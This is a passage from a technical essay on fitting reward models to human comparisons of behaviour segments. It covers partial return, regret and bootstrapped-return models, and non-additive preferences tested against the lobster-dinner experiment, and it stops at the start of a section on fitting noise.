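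The program then adjusts the rewards to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen segment. If the model assigns a segment 73 percent, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses it and 1.31 when they choose the other one. A model that always assigns 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

The formula's assumption is called the partial return model because only the part of the return within each segment affects the choice. Under this model, how often people choose a segment measures how much better it is. If 73 percent choose the first segment, its total reward must be larger by about 1. People's disagreements and errors therefore help determine the estimated sizes of the rewards.

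With this procedure, the agent learned most of the tasks even though contractors judged less than 1 percent of its behaviour, and on some of them it did better than an agent trained on the true reward. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison and at most five hours for a task.

### Where discounting comes in

The formula has no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming people don't care when things happen within a segment, and that including a discount or inferring one from people's choices would also be reasonable. Discounting usually comes in later, when the engineer trains the agent to maximise the discounted sum of the fitted rewards.

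The two stages can then conflict. Suppose people choose an item worth 8 over an item worth 5, even when the item worth 8 takes five steps longer to reach. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 values the item worth 8 at 8 × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7, so it takes the item worth 5.

People who do discount cause a different conflict. Suppose someone discounts at 0.9 per step, and a treasure worth 10 to them appears only in the last step of ten-step segments. The treasure adds only about 3.9 to how much they value a segment, so a reward model fitted without discounting gives it a reward of about 3.9. Training the agent with γ = 0.9 then discounts that reward again.

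In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect that engineers should use the person's own discount factor at both stages. But they point out that nobody can observe that factor, and that most people don't discount at a constant rate. They call their advice speculative because no one had studied the question rigorously.

If each segment has only one step, γ cannot be inferred from people's choices because it has no effect on the first reward. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of the method, in training language models, are of this kind because they treat a whole reply as one step. A single reward for the whole reply can represent any preference about the order of its parts. Summing becomes an issue when engineers add rewards over smaller pieces of a reply or over several turns of a conversation.

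### A constant that the comparisons can't reveal

Adding the same constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it does not affect the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to choose the zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the fitted rewards to average zero.

The constant matters when the agent can affect how long a task lasts. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the task otherwise stops after 20 steps. Going straight to the goal scores −3, and never reaching it scores −20. Adding 2 to every reward changes these scores to 3 and 20, so the agent will avoid the goal. Yet both reward functions fit people's choices equally well when the segments being compared have the same length.

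This problem arose in Knox and colleagues' experiments, where the partial return model performed extremely badly on tasks that end at a goal until they added a correction. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps.

Comparing segments of different lengths would help determine the constant, because adding 2 to every reward raises the longer segment's total by more. But this works only if people give duration the same weight as a sum does, and most of the students in the cold-water experiment didn't.

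### Fitting the five weekends

Correcting the discount and the constant doesn't help if people don't sum rewards. In Loewenstein and Prelec's experiment with five weekends, 12 percent of visitors wanted the French dinner on the first weekend rather than the third. When both options also ended with a lobster dinner, 51 percent wanted the French dinner on the first weekend.

Let F be the reward for the French dinner and H the reward for a dinner at home. In both choices, the total for having the French dinner first minus the total for having it third is

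(F + γ²H) − (H + γ²F) = (1 − γ²)(F − H)

because everything else cancels, including the lobster. The model must therefore give both choices the same probability. The probability that best fits a set of yes-or-no answers is the overall share of yeses, which here is the average of 12 and 51 percent, or 31.5 percent.

| | French first, no lobster | French first, with lobster | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
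| What people chose | 12% | 51% | 0.53 |
| Best sum, any γ | 31.5% | 31.5% | 0.62 |
| Best sum, γ at most 1 and F above H | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The loss in the first row is the lowest that any model could achieve by giving each choice its own probability.

The model gives 31.5 percent only if the difference between the totals is ln(0.315/0.685), or about −0.78. If the French dinner is better than a dinner at home, F − H is positive, so γ must be above 1. For example, if F − H = 1, γ must be about 1.33. If the engineer keeps γ at or below 1, the difference can't be negative, so the best available value is 0, which gives 50 percent for both choices, no better than guessing. The standard procedure sets γ to 1 in the fit, which makes the difference 0 whatever the rewards are, so the engineer can't learn from these choices how good the dinners are.

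The fitted rewards can even get people's preference between the two dinners backwards. Suppose the engineer fixes γ at 0.9 and lets the program choose any rewards. The program can then reach 31.5 percent by making the French dinner 4.1 points worse than a dinner at home, since 0.19 × (−4.1) is about −0.78. This model predicts that 98 percent of people who could have either dinner tonight would eat at home. Adding enough direct choices between the two dinners to the data would correct this mistake, but the model would then predict at least 50 percent for both of the original choices.

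More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If 100 times as many visitors chose in the same proportions, the best fit would still be 31.5 percent. The standard error, calculated as if all the choices were independent, would fall from about 4.6 percentage points to 0.5, so the engineer would become more confident in a figure that is wrong for both choices. A larger neural network wouldn't help either if the reward for each weekend still depended only on that weekend's dinner.

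The fitted rewards do depend on which comparisons the engineer chooses, even though people's preferences stay the same. If three-quarters of the comparisons included the lobster, the best fit would be about 41 percent instead of 31.5.

A sum can also make a consistent person look random. Suppose someone always wants the French dinner on the third weekend when there is no lobster, and on the first weekend when there is. The best-fitting sum gives each choice a 50 percent probability, the same as for someone who tosses a coin. Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, but this doesn't help because it affects both choices equally.

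### Small errors in the fit, large errors in behaviour

An agent trained on the fitted rewards can behave much worse than the errors in the fit suggest. Suppose the diner who dislikes repetition values an Italian dinner at 5.5 and a Thai dinner at 5, and loses 2 for eating the same cuisine twice in a row. An engineer asks the diner to compare every pair of two-night sequences many times. The diner's choices follow the logistic formula, but with the true value of each sequence in place of a sum of rewards.

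The undiscounted sum that best fits these choices gives Italian a reward about 0.35 higher than Thai. An agent that maximises this sum will serve Italian every night. Over ten nights, that is worth 55 − 18 = 37 to the diner, whereas alternating is worth 52.5. The worst possible plan, serving Thai every night, is worth 32.

If the engineer had used one-night segments, the model would have fit perfectly. The diner chooses a single Italian dinner over a Thai one 62 percent of the time, which implies a reward difference of 0.5. But the agent would still serve Italian every night. Short segments can therefore hide the failure of a summed model without preventing it. In a clip of one or two seconds, there is little time to spread out treats or tire of repetition, but the agent uses the fitted rewards to plan over much longer periods.

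### Judging a segment by where it leads

The best-known criticism of the partial return model is that people look beyond the end of the segment. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step and is five steps from its goal. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Most people would presumably prefer the segment in which the agent gets closer.

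Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret is

V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the largest total that the agent could still collect from a given state. In the example, V*(start) is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the agent has −2 and can still get −3, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, it has −2 and can still get only −7, so the regret is 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic formula gives the better segment a probability of 98 percent.

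Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned the rules, played some practice rounds, and then compared pairs of three-step segments. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices.

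On choices left out of the fit, the regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial return model had a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57 and 54 percent for the choices people actually made. The regret model is clearly better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The gap also depends on the questions, since the two models disagree on many of the pairs.

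A more direct check supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with correlations of about 0.3. When Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to the choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model from small samples, and both models always produced it from large ones. They had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model, which had done worse than random driving without that data.

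The regret model also has a theoretical advantage when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Someone who always chooses the segment with the larger reward will prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then no longer be worth taking. Their answers rank the outcomes but don't show how much better one is than another, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory measures through choices between gambles. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the segment with the better decision, even if that decision was a gamble that lost, so their answers show whether the gamble was worth taking.

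An engineer using the partial return model can tell the two prizes apart if people's errors follow the logistic formula exactly, because people will then choose the larger prize over the safe option slightly more often than the smaller one. Knox and colleagues think engineers shouldn't rely on errors having such a precise form.

People can judge regret only if they know the best behaviour, and computing it requires solving the task again as the fitted rewards change. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) suggest that people instead imagine the agent continuing to behave as it does in the segment. Their formula adds the discounted rewards within the segment to a discounted estimate of what the agent would earn from the last step onwards. This requires people to extrapolate from what they see, but not to know the best policy.

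If people judge by regret and an engineer fits a partial return model anyway, the damage may be limited. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that the fitted rewards will approximate each action's advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best available action. The best action has an advantage of 0 and the others have negative advantages, so an agent that maximises these rewards still behaves optimally. But the advantages depend on the surroundings. If a road on the delivery route closes, a turn that used to be a mistake may become the best move, and the fitted rewards will still penalise it.

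### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret also assumes that people are right about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. One segment moves it a step left, towards the edge of a grid, and has a reward of −1. Another moves it closer to the treasure and has a reward of −2. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge might prefer the first segment, because they think it leads to a shortcut. An agent that knows the edges don't connect, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

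Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is

sum of rewards + V(end)

where V is the person's own estimate of how much reward will follow, whether or not it is correct. Fitting this formula to people's choices gives both a reward function and a value function. In the example, the mistaken belief makes V high at the left edge, while the reward there stays low.

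The fit can separate the reward from V because the reward for a step counts whenever the step occurs, while V counts only for the state in which a segment ends. Suppose a chess player prefers segments that end with capturing the opponent's queen. If they don't care whether they captured the queen in games they won, the capture has no reward, and its appeal must come from V. A partial return model fitted only to segments from the middle of games would give the capture a reward, and an agent might then try to capture queens instead of winning.

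Marklund and Van Roy derive the bootstrapped return from two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over endless futures, with γ approaching 1. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They also assume the person imagines that a segment has no permanent effect on how often the agent visits each state. Under these conditions, some reward function and value function represent the choices between segments, and any reward function that does so also represents the person's preferences over endless futures. The method also works if people judge by partial return, because V can then be constant.

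### Looking ahead is different from not adding

All these alternatives still add up rewards. The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps, and Marklund and Van Roy assume in their first axiom that a sum represents what the person wants in the long run. They object that the partial return model leaves out rewards that come after the segment. Knox and colleagues' experiment couldn't have shown that people don't add up rewards, because they told participants what each event was worth and asked them to maximise the total.

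In the lobster experiment, both options in each choice start the same way and end with the same dinner. If people's expectations about the sixth weekend depend only on the fifth weekend's dinner, V(end) is the same for both options and cancels. The bootstrapped return therefore gives the same probability with and without the lobster, and its best fit is also 31.5 percent. Regret cancels in the same way.

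Conversely, someone who adds rewards can violate the partial return model. Suppose they prefer (2,3,4) to (4,3,2) only because they expect the trends to continue, as Frederick and Loewenstein suggested. Both sequences total 9, so the partial return model can't represent this preference, but the bootstrapped return can.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same criticism to language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue. This criticism also concerns where a sequence leads rather than whether its value is the sum of its parts' values.

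### Teaching people to fit the model

Engineers can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. The second taught people to calculate one of these figures and choose by it. The third changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making.

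The table shows how many choices matched each rule, with and without an attempt to influence people towards it. The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Partial return, without | Partial return, with | Regret, without | Regret, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
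| Training in a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures isn't possible in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward function. Training is possible and had a large effect on how well choices matched partial return, even when people learned the rule in one game and applied it in another. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. Without any intervention, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in all four experiments.

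Bringing people's choices closer to the preference model usually led to better reward functions, but not always. In the main training experiment, people who had learned to choose by partial return matched the model much more closely than the control group, but the reward functions fitted to their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's inability to identify the right rewards. People's choices can therefore fit a model closely without providing the information needed to train a good agent.

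The main objection is that training people changes the evidence, so a better fit doesn't show that a sum represents what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. This is plausible in their game, where the researchers set the rewards. But people didn't fully accept the partial return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), their average rating was 4.2 for this rule and 6.3 for the rule based on regret.

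How much the objection matters depends on what people learn to ignore. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the score so far or to where the path leads. Asking only about the score so far loses little, because the agent can work out what is likely to happen next. Teaching people to ignore how the parts of a sequence affect one another loses more. If the museum visitors had learned to value each dinner separately and add the results, the lobster might have made no difference to their choices. The reward model would have fit their answers better, but the engineer would have lost the only evidence that they wanted to spread out their treats, and no later calculation could recover it.

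Training people to answer more like the summed model is easier to defend when their reason for not summing is a mistake. For example, teaching them to consider duration before comparing two painful episodes would probably bring their answers closer to what they want. An engineer therefore has to decide which departures from summing are mistakes before designing the training, and can't justify that decision by the model's improved fit to people's answers.

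### What researchers assume now

Assmus and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that most of the literature still assumes the partial return model. Other recent papers are consistent with this. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also asks people to explain their choices, but still predicts those choices by combining a reward for each step into one score for the segment. It acknowledges that comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step.

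Many experiments replace people with programs that sum rewards. In the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the simulated person always prefers the segment with the larger sum. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) adds several kinds of noise to such answers, including "myopia", which gives the steps of a segment unequal weights. Treating this as noise assumes that anyone who cares when things happen is making an error. Such experiments can show that a method recovers rewards efficiently from people who sum them, but not what happens with people who don't.

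*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses summed rewards to generate preferences, but compares whole trajectories instead of segments. This avoids the problem of looking ahead, because regret and partial return agree if both trajectories begin and end in the same state and actions have predictable results. Comparing whole trajectories does not solve non-additivity, which appeared in the lobster experiment even though people there compared complete sequences.

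*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) comes closer to the problem. Its simulated users score nonlinear features of a whole segment, and it fits a standard model with one reward per step. These scores need not be sums over steps. But the users are still programs, so the results can't show how often real people judge segments this way.

Some evidence shows that real people's judgements can differ from a given sum of rewards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour with each segment's return shown on screen. In some kinds of comparison, most preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. However, the displayed return came from the researchers' reward function, and the volunteers might have been adding up rewards of their own that included a penalty for clumsiness.

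No published experiment appears to have tested separability directly on the judgements people give to train reward models. The design of the lobster experiment would carry over easily. Researchers could show people two segments in which a robot does the same two tasks in opposite orders and returns to the same position, then add the same ending to both. They could repeat the comparison with a different ending and see whether the proportion of people who prefer each order changes. Because both segments finish in the same state, expectations about the future should be the same for both, so a change would be evidence against summing rewards and not just against the partial return model.

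Such a test would need relatively few comparisons. About 390 independent choices for each ending would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared between several hundred and several thousand pairs for a single task.

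## Which other reward models can represent these judgements, and at what cost?

The lobster experiment is a useful test of any replacement for the discounted sum. Most of the museum visitors wanted the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first, but about half wanted it on the first once both options ended with a lobster dinner. A model passes if it can represent someone who chooses the third weekend without the lobster dinner and the first weekend with it. Several popular alternatives fail, and those that pass are harder to learn or act on.

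### Changing the discount

The mildest change is to give each period its own reward function. Hyperbolic discounting is a special case, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) after a delay of t. The value is still a sum over periods, so the lobster adds the same amount to both options and can't change the preference.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes learning harder, since the usual one-step update needs a constant discount factor. But the hyperbolic weight on a reward t steps away, 1/(1 + kt), is the average of g^(kt) over all values of g between 0 and 1. For example, if k = 0.5 and t = 2, the weight is 0.5, which is the average of g. For any single g, the discount factor per step is constant at g^k, so an agent can learn an ordinary value function for each of several values of g and average the results. This takes several value functions instead of one, and an agent that keeps measuring delays from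 the present will still abandon some of its plans.

A more promising change is to let the discount depend on the outcome. In the theorems on uncertain outcomes, each step has its own reward r and its own multiplier m on everything that follows, and such preferences can violate separability. But consider two steps, a and b, in either order, followed by c:

a, b, c: r(a) + m(a) r(b) + m(a) m(b) r(c)

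b, a, c: r(b) + m(b) r(a) + m(a) m(b) r(c)

Both orders multiply the last outcome's reward by the same product, m(a) m(b), so that term cancels when we compare the two sequences. In the five-weekend experiment, the lobster follows one French dinner and three dinners at home whichever option the person chooses, so its multiplier is always m(French) m(home)³. These models can violate separability only when the earlier parts of two sequences contain different outcomes, such as a good day in place of a bad one. They therefore can't violate it in the lobster experiment, which changes only the order of the earlier dinners.

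Combining the two changes works, although each fails alone. Suppose a French dinner has a reward of 1 on the first weekend and 1.5 on the third, the lobster has a reward of 2, and dinners at home have a reward of 0. Suppose also that a French dinner on the third weekend halves the value of whatever follows, and every other multiplier is 1.

| Last dinner | French first | French third |
|---|---|---|
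| Home | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lobster | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 |

The agent only needs to know the date. However, this model assumes memorylessness, so the best way to spend the remaining weekends can't depend on how the earlier ones were spent. The average ratings from the first study by Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that it does depend on this. Here 0, 1 and 2 stand for boring, moderately enjoyable and very enjoyable weekends.

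| First two weekends | Followed by 0, 1, 2 | Followed by 1, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 6.81 | 6.08 |
| 1, 0 | 5.60 | 7.32 |

Swapping the first two weekends reverses the preference between options for the last three, apparently because people dislike two boring weekends in a row. These preferences are averages over 52 people, so no one person necessarily had both. But a model that reproduces them must use information about earlier weekends, not just the date.

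### Adding the past to the state

At the extreme, the state can include everything that has happened so far. The reward for step t after history h is then u(h·t) − u(h), the amount by which the step changes the sequence's utility. Suppose that, with the other dinners at home, having French first is worth 1 and having it third is worth 2, and that adding the lobster makes these plans worth 4 and 3. The reward for the lobster is then 4 − 1 = 3 after the first history and 3 − 2 = 1 after the second, so the rewards for the two plans add up to 4 and 3.

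Rewards that depend on every dinner so far could represent the opposite preferences equally well, or those of a person who liked lobster only after an even number of dinners at home. Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" in this form. It is true of everyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it doesn't predict how someone would rank a sequence they haven't been asked about. With three kinds of dinner and five weekends, there are also 363 rewards to learn instead of three.

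A model with a smaller memory can predict preferences. Suppose the state includes only the number of weekends since the last treat, or since the start if there hasn't been one. A treat earns its usual reward, 1 for French and 2 for lobster, plus a bonus of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 after zero, one, two or three weekends at home. Without a lobster dinner, French first is worth 1 and French third is worth 1.5, so third is better. With lobster on the fifth weekend, French first is worth 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and French third is worth 1.5 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.7, so first is better. This model has at most 15 rewards. If the bonus stops growing after three weekends, the model also predicts that people will again prefer French third if the lobster dinner moves to the eighth weekend.

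Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that a person's preferences require. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step they have in common. For example, a diner who dislikes repetition and cares only about the dinners still to come needs just two memory states, one for all histories that end with Italian food and one for all that end with Thai food, however many nights there are. If no histories can be merged, the memory grows with every period. Haskell's method takes the person's preferences as given, so it shows what an agent should remember but not how to learn this from a few hundred comparisons.

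### A memory that depends on the future

Some preferences can be represented by adding only the total reward so far to the state. Haskell cites earlier work that does this to handle attitudes to risk. It would also be enough for the formula that Andersen and colleagues fitted to the Danish data, which is a power of the discounted total.

Loewenstein and Prelec's formula for improvement and spreading requires a weekend's reward to depend on later outcomes as well as earlier ones, because it compares what a person has received so far with an even share of the final total. Suppose the French dinner is worth 1 and the lobster dinner on the fifth weekend is worth 2. After the second weekend, someone who has had the French dinner is 0.6 ahead of an even share if no lobster is coming, but 0.2 behind if it is.

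This isn't a problem if the final total is known in advance, as when a robot chooses the order of a fixed list of tasks. The date and the running total then determine each period's deviation from an even share, d_t, and the period's reward is u_t + βd_t + σ|d_t|. With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2, French first scores 0.40 and French third 0.76 without the lobster. With the lobster, they score 2.64 and 2.60, so the formula narrowly passes the test.

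If the total isn't known in advance, the agent has to remember how it built up, not just the running total. Suppose the first three of five weekends are worth 1, 0, 1 in one history and 0, 2, 0 in another, so both add up to 2. If the last two weekends are worth nothing, the absolute deviations from the five-weekend mean add up to 0.8 more in the second history than in the first. If the last two weekends bring another 3, they add up to 2 more. The agent can't tell which difference will apply until the end. It could use a forecast of the total instead, but the rewards for past weekends would then change whenever the forecast did.

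Even this much memory doesn't produce the pattern in the ratings above. In Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, the order of the first two weekends can't affect the ranking of the last three. The fitted formula predicts that 0, 1, 2 will be rated 0.03 higher than 1, 0, 2 in both rows of the table, but it was actually rated 0.73 higher in one row and 1.72 lower in the other.

### Learning what to remember

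Engineers rarely know which parts of the past matter to people, so some have tried to learn this from data. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, used neural networks with a hidden state, a short list of numbers that the network updates after every step. The reward for a step depends on both the step and the hidden state. The hidden state might represent a fact about the world that the ordinary state leaves out, or something about the person, such as their mood. The networks are trained by multiple instance learning, in which a program is given a label for a whole collection of items and has to work out what each item contributed. Here the collection is a trajectory and the label is its total score.

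In one of the five tasks, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The table shows the mean squared errors of four models on this task.

| Model | Error in the total | Error in each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Scores the whole trajectory, then takes differences | 0.36 | 0.010 |
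| Adds up rewards that depend on memory | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Same, but also sees the current step directly | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model in the second row calculates u(h·t) − u(h) using a learned estimate of u. It had the smallest error in the total, but its rewards for single steps were nearly as inaccurate as those of the model without memory. Early and colleagues think this is because the network never had to produce rewards for single steps during training. The formula is exact for the true utility, but it can therefore give inaccurate rewards when the utility is estimated.

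Like the reward model, the agent needs a memory. Agents that received the true rewards but not the hidden information did poorly, since they couldn't tell, for example, whether they had the key. Agents trained on the learned rewards and hidden state of the model in the last row did much better. On two of the five tasks, they beat agents that had both the true rewards and the true hidden information.

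The same model was fairly robust to labelling errors. In nearly every test, the researchers had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before it performed as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels. But the labels came from programs rather than people, and the researchers chose the size of the hidden state knowing that two numbers would be enough.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) fitted a model with memory to human comparisons of segments, making the comparisons themselves. The model gives each step a reward r_t, which depends on the segment up to that point, and a weight w_t, which depends on the whole segment. The segment's score is Σ w_t r_t.

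Changing the weights alone can represent the lobster reversal. Let the rewards for home, French and lobster be 0, 1 and 2. Without the lobster, suppose the first weekend has a weight of 0.1 and the third 0.3, so French on the first weekend scores 0.1 and French on the third scores 0.3. With the lobster, suppose these two weights swap and the fifth weekend has a weight of 0.4. French on the first weekend then scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and French on the third scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

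However, Kim and colleagues used the weights only to fit the comparisons. They trained the agent on the rewards alone, and suggested that future work use the weights in training too. In the example, the undiscounted rewards total 1 without the lobster and 3 with it, whichever weekend has the French dinner. The reward model would predict the person's choices correctly, but an agent trained only on its rewards would be indifferent between the two orders.

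The table shows the average scores of agents trained on different rewards, with four tasks in each row.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Learned, no memory | Learned, recurrent network | Learned, Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Models with memory didn't always do better than the model without it. The recurrent network, which used the design of Early and colleagues, did worse on six of the 12 tasks, and the Preference Transformer did worse on two.

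These scores also don't show that people's judgements weren't additive. The Preference Transformer did well even when a program made the comparisons by adding up the benchmark's rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history produces rewards that are easier for an agent to learn from, which would help even if people judged sequences by adding up rewards. Their double backflip experiment is better evidence that memory is necessary. A simulated one-legged robot learned the move from 300 comparisons when the reward had memory, but failed when the reward had none and so couldn't depend on the number of rotations completed. As with the key, though, the missing information was a fact about the world rather than a preference for a particular order.

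*PrefMoE* (2026) notes that researchers have moved towards models that read whole segments, but that they typically fit a single model to everyone's answers. This can create false evidence of memory. Suppose everyone adds up rewards, but the group asked the question with the lobster has different tastes from the group asked the question without it. A flexible model could attribute the difference between the groups' answers to the lobster. Loewenstein and Prelec avoided this problem by asking the same visitors both questions. *PrefMoE* instead uses several sub-models to capture the different criteria that people apply.

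In *RLAF* (2025), the designer writes the memory in advance as an automaton, which has a fixed list of modes and rules for moving between them. The automaton compares segments in place of a person, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. The resulting policy is provably close to optimal if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. An automaton that counted the weekends since the last treat could represent the lobster reversal. But the designer would already have to know that this count matters, because the method can't discover preferences about sequences.

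### Peaks and drops

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tried to learn from the moments when people step in to correct a robot. The data were 876 corrections by people watching a robot arm pick up and place objects. One version of the method assumes that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person intervenes. A "peak-and-drop" version, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that the value rises to a peak and then falls. The data don't show when the peak occurred, so this version alternates between estimating its timing and fitting the values.

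The simpler assumption, a steady fall, worked better when Wang compared settings for the method. Its average error in predicting the time until a correction was 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak and drop, which was also worse at inferring the person's goal. One possible reason is that people decide to intervene while watching, whereas the peak-end rule describes how they judge an episode afterwards.

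The order of the values mattered, because shuffling them over time made most of the models worse at predicting corrections. But Wang scores a trajectory by averaging the values of its moments, so a last moment shared by two trajectories still cancels when they are compared, as it would in a sum, unless the description of each moment includes the past. Wang didn't use the learned values to train a robot.

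### Scoring a whole reply or conversation

Giving a language model's whole reply a single score avoids summing, so it passes the lobster test. But a single score also makes it harder to work out which steps made the score high or low (credit assignment).

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer wants to know whether an action at step 40 adds 1 to the score. With a separate reward for that step, the engineer could see this immediately. If only the total is available, the other 99 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. The engineer would then need about 800 attempts with the action and 800 without it to estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.5.

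Summing rewards causes the same problem when a conversation has several replies. A joke may improve one reply but spoil the conversation if the last three replies also ended with a joke. A reward model can represent this if it scores the latest reply given the conversation so far. The language model already receives the same text as input, so it needs no extra memory.

Comparisons between two replies to the same conversation can't show whether one conversation history was better than another, because adding a constant to every reward after a particular history doesn't change any of these comparisons. In the dinner example, they can show only that lobster is worth 3 more than a dinner at home after one history and 1 more after another. An agent that plans the whole conversation also needs to know which history is better. People could compare entire conversations instead, but each answer would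 take much longer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) train agents directly on pairwise preferences, which can express some goals that numerical rewards can't. They define a setting in which policies that depend only on the current state do as well as policies that remember the whole history. This can't hold for every preference about sequences. For example, the robot that has to bring back one red and one blue block might get either colour from the first shelf by chance. Unless the state includes that block's colour, the robot has to remember it to choose correctly at the second shelf.

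### Rewarding pleasant surprises

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents choose their own goals by looking for results that are better than they expected. At each step, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

where V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from state s. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors. Gershman argues that this explains why people like improving sequences, because the errors approximate the rate at which the estimated value is rising before the agent reaches its goal.

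If the estimates stay fixed, however, the formula doesn't favour improvement. Writing V̂_0, V̂_1 and V̂_2 for the estimates at the start of each of three steps, the total is

(r_0 + γV̂_1 − V̂_0) + γ(r_1 + γV̂_2 − V̂_1) + γ²(r_2 − V̂_2) = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 − V̂_0

The later estimates cancel, leaving the discounted sum minus the initial estimate. Plans that start from the same state have the same initial estimate, so the agent ranks them as a discounted sum would. Gershman notes that the two objectives are equivalent up to a constant. For the three-day holiday at γ = 0.9, with an initial estimate of 12, the improving order scores 0.6 and the declining order scores 2.5.

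A preference for improvement appears if expectations change during the sequence. Suppose someone expects 0 at first, moves their expectation halfway towards each outcome, and adds up the surprises without discounting. Three outcomes then have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the improving holiday scores 12.5 and the declining one scores 5. But because the weights are fixed, the lobster still adds the same amount to both options and can't change which one scores higher.

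Counting disappointments double makes the total non-additive, but it changes the preference in the wrong direction. With dinners worth 0, 1 and 2, adding the lobster raises the advantage of having the French dinner third from 0.375 to about 0.56, whereas the museum visitors became less willing to wait for the French dinner when the lobster was added.

### Fitting noise

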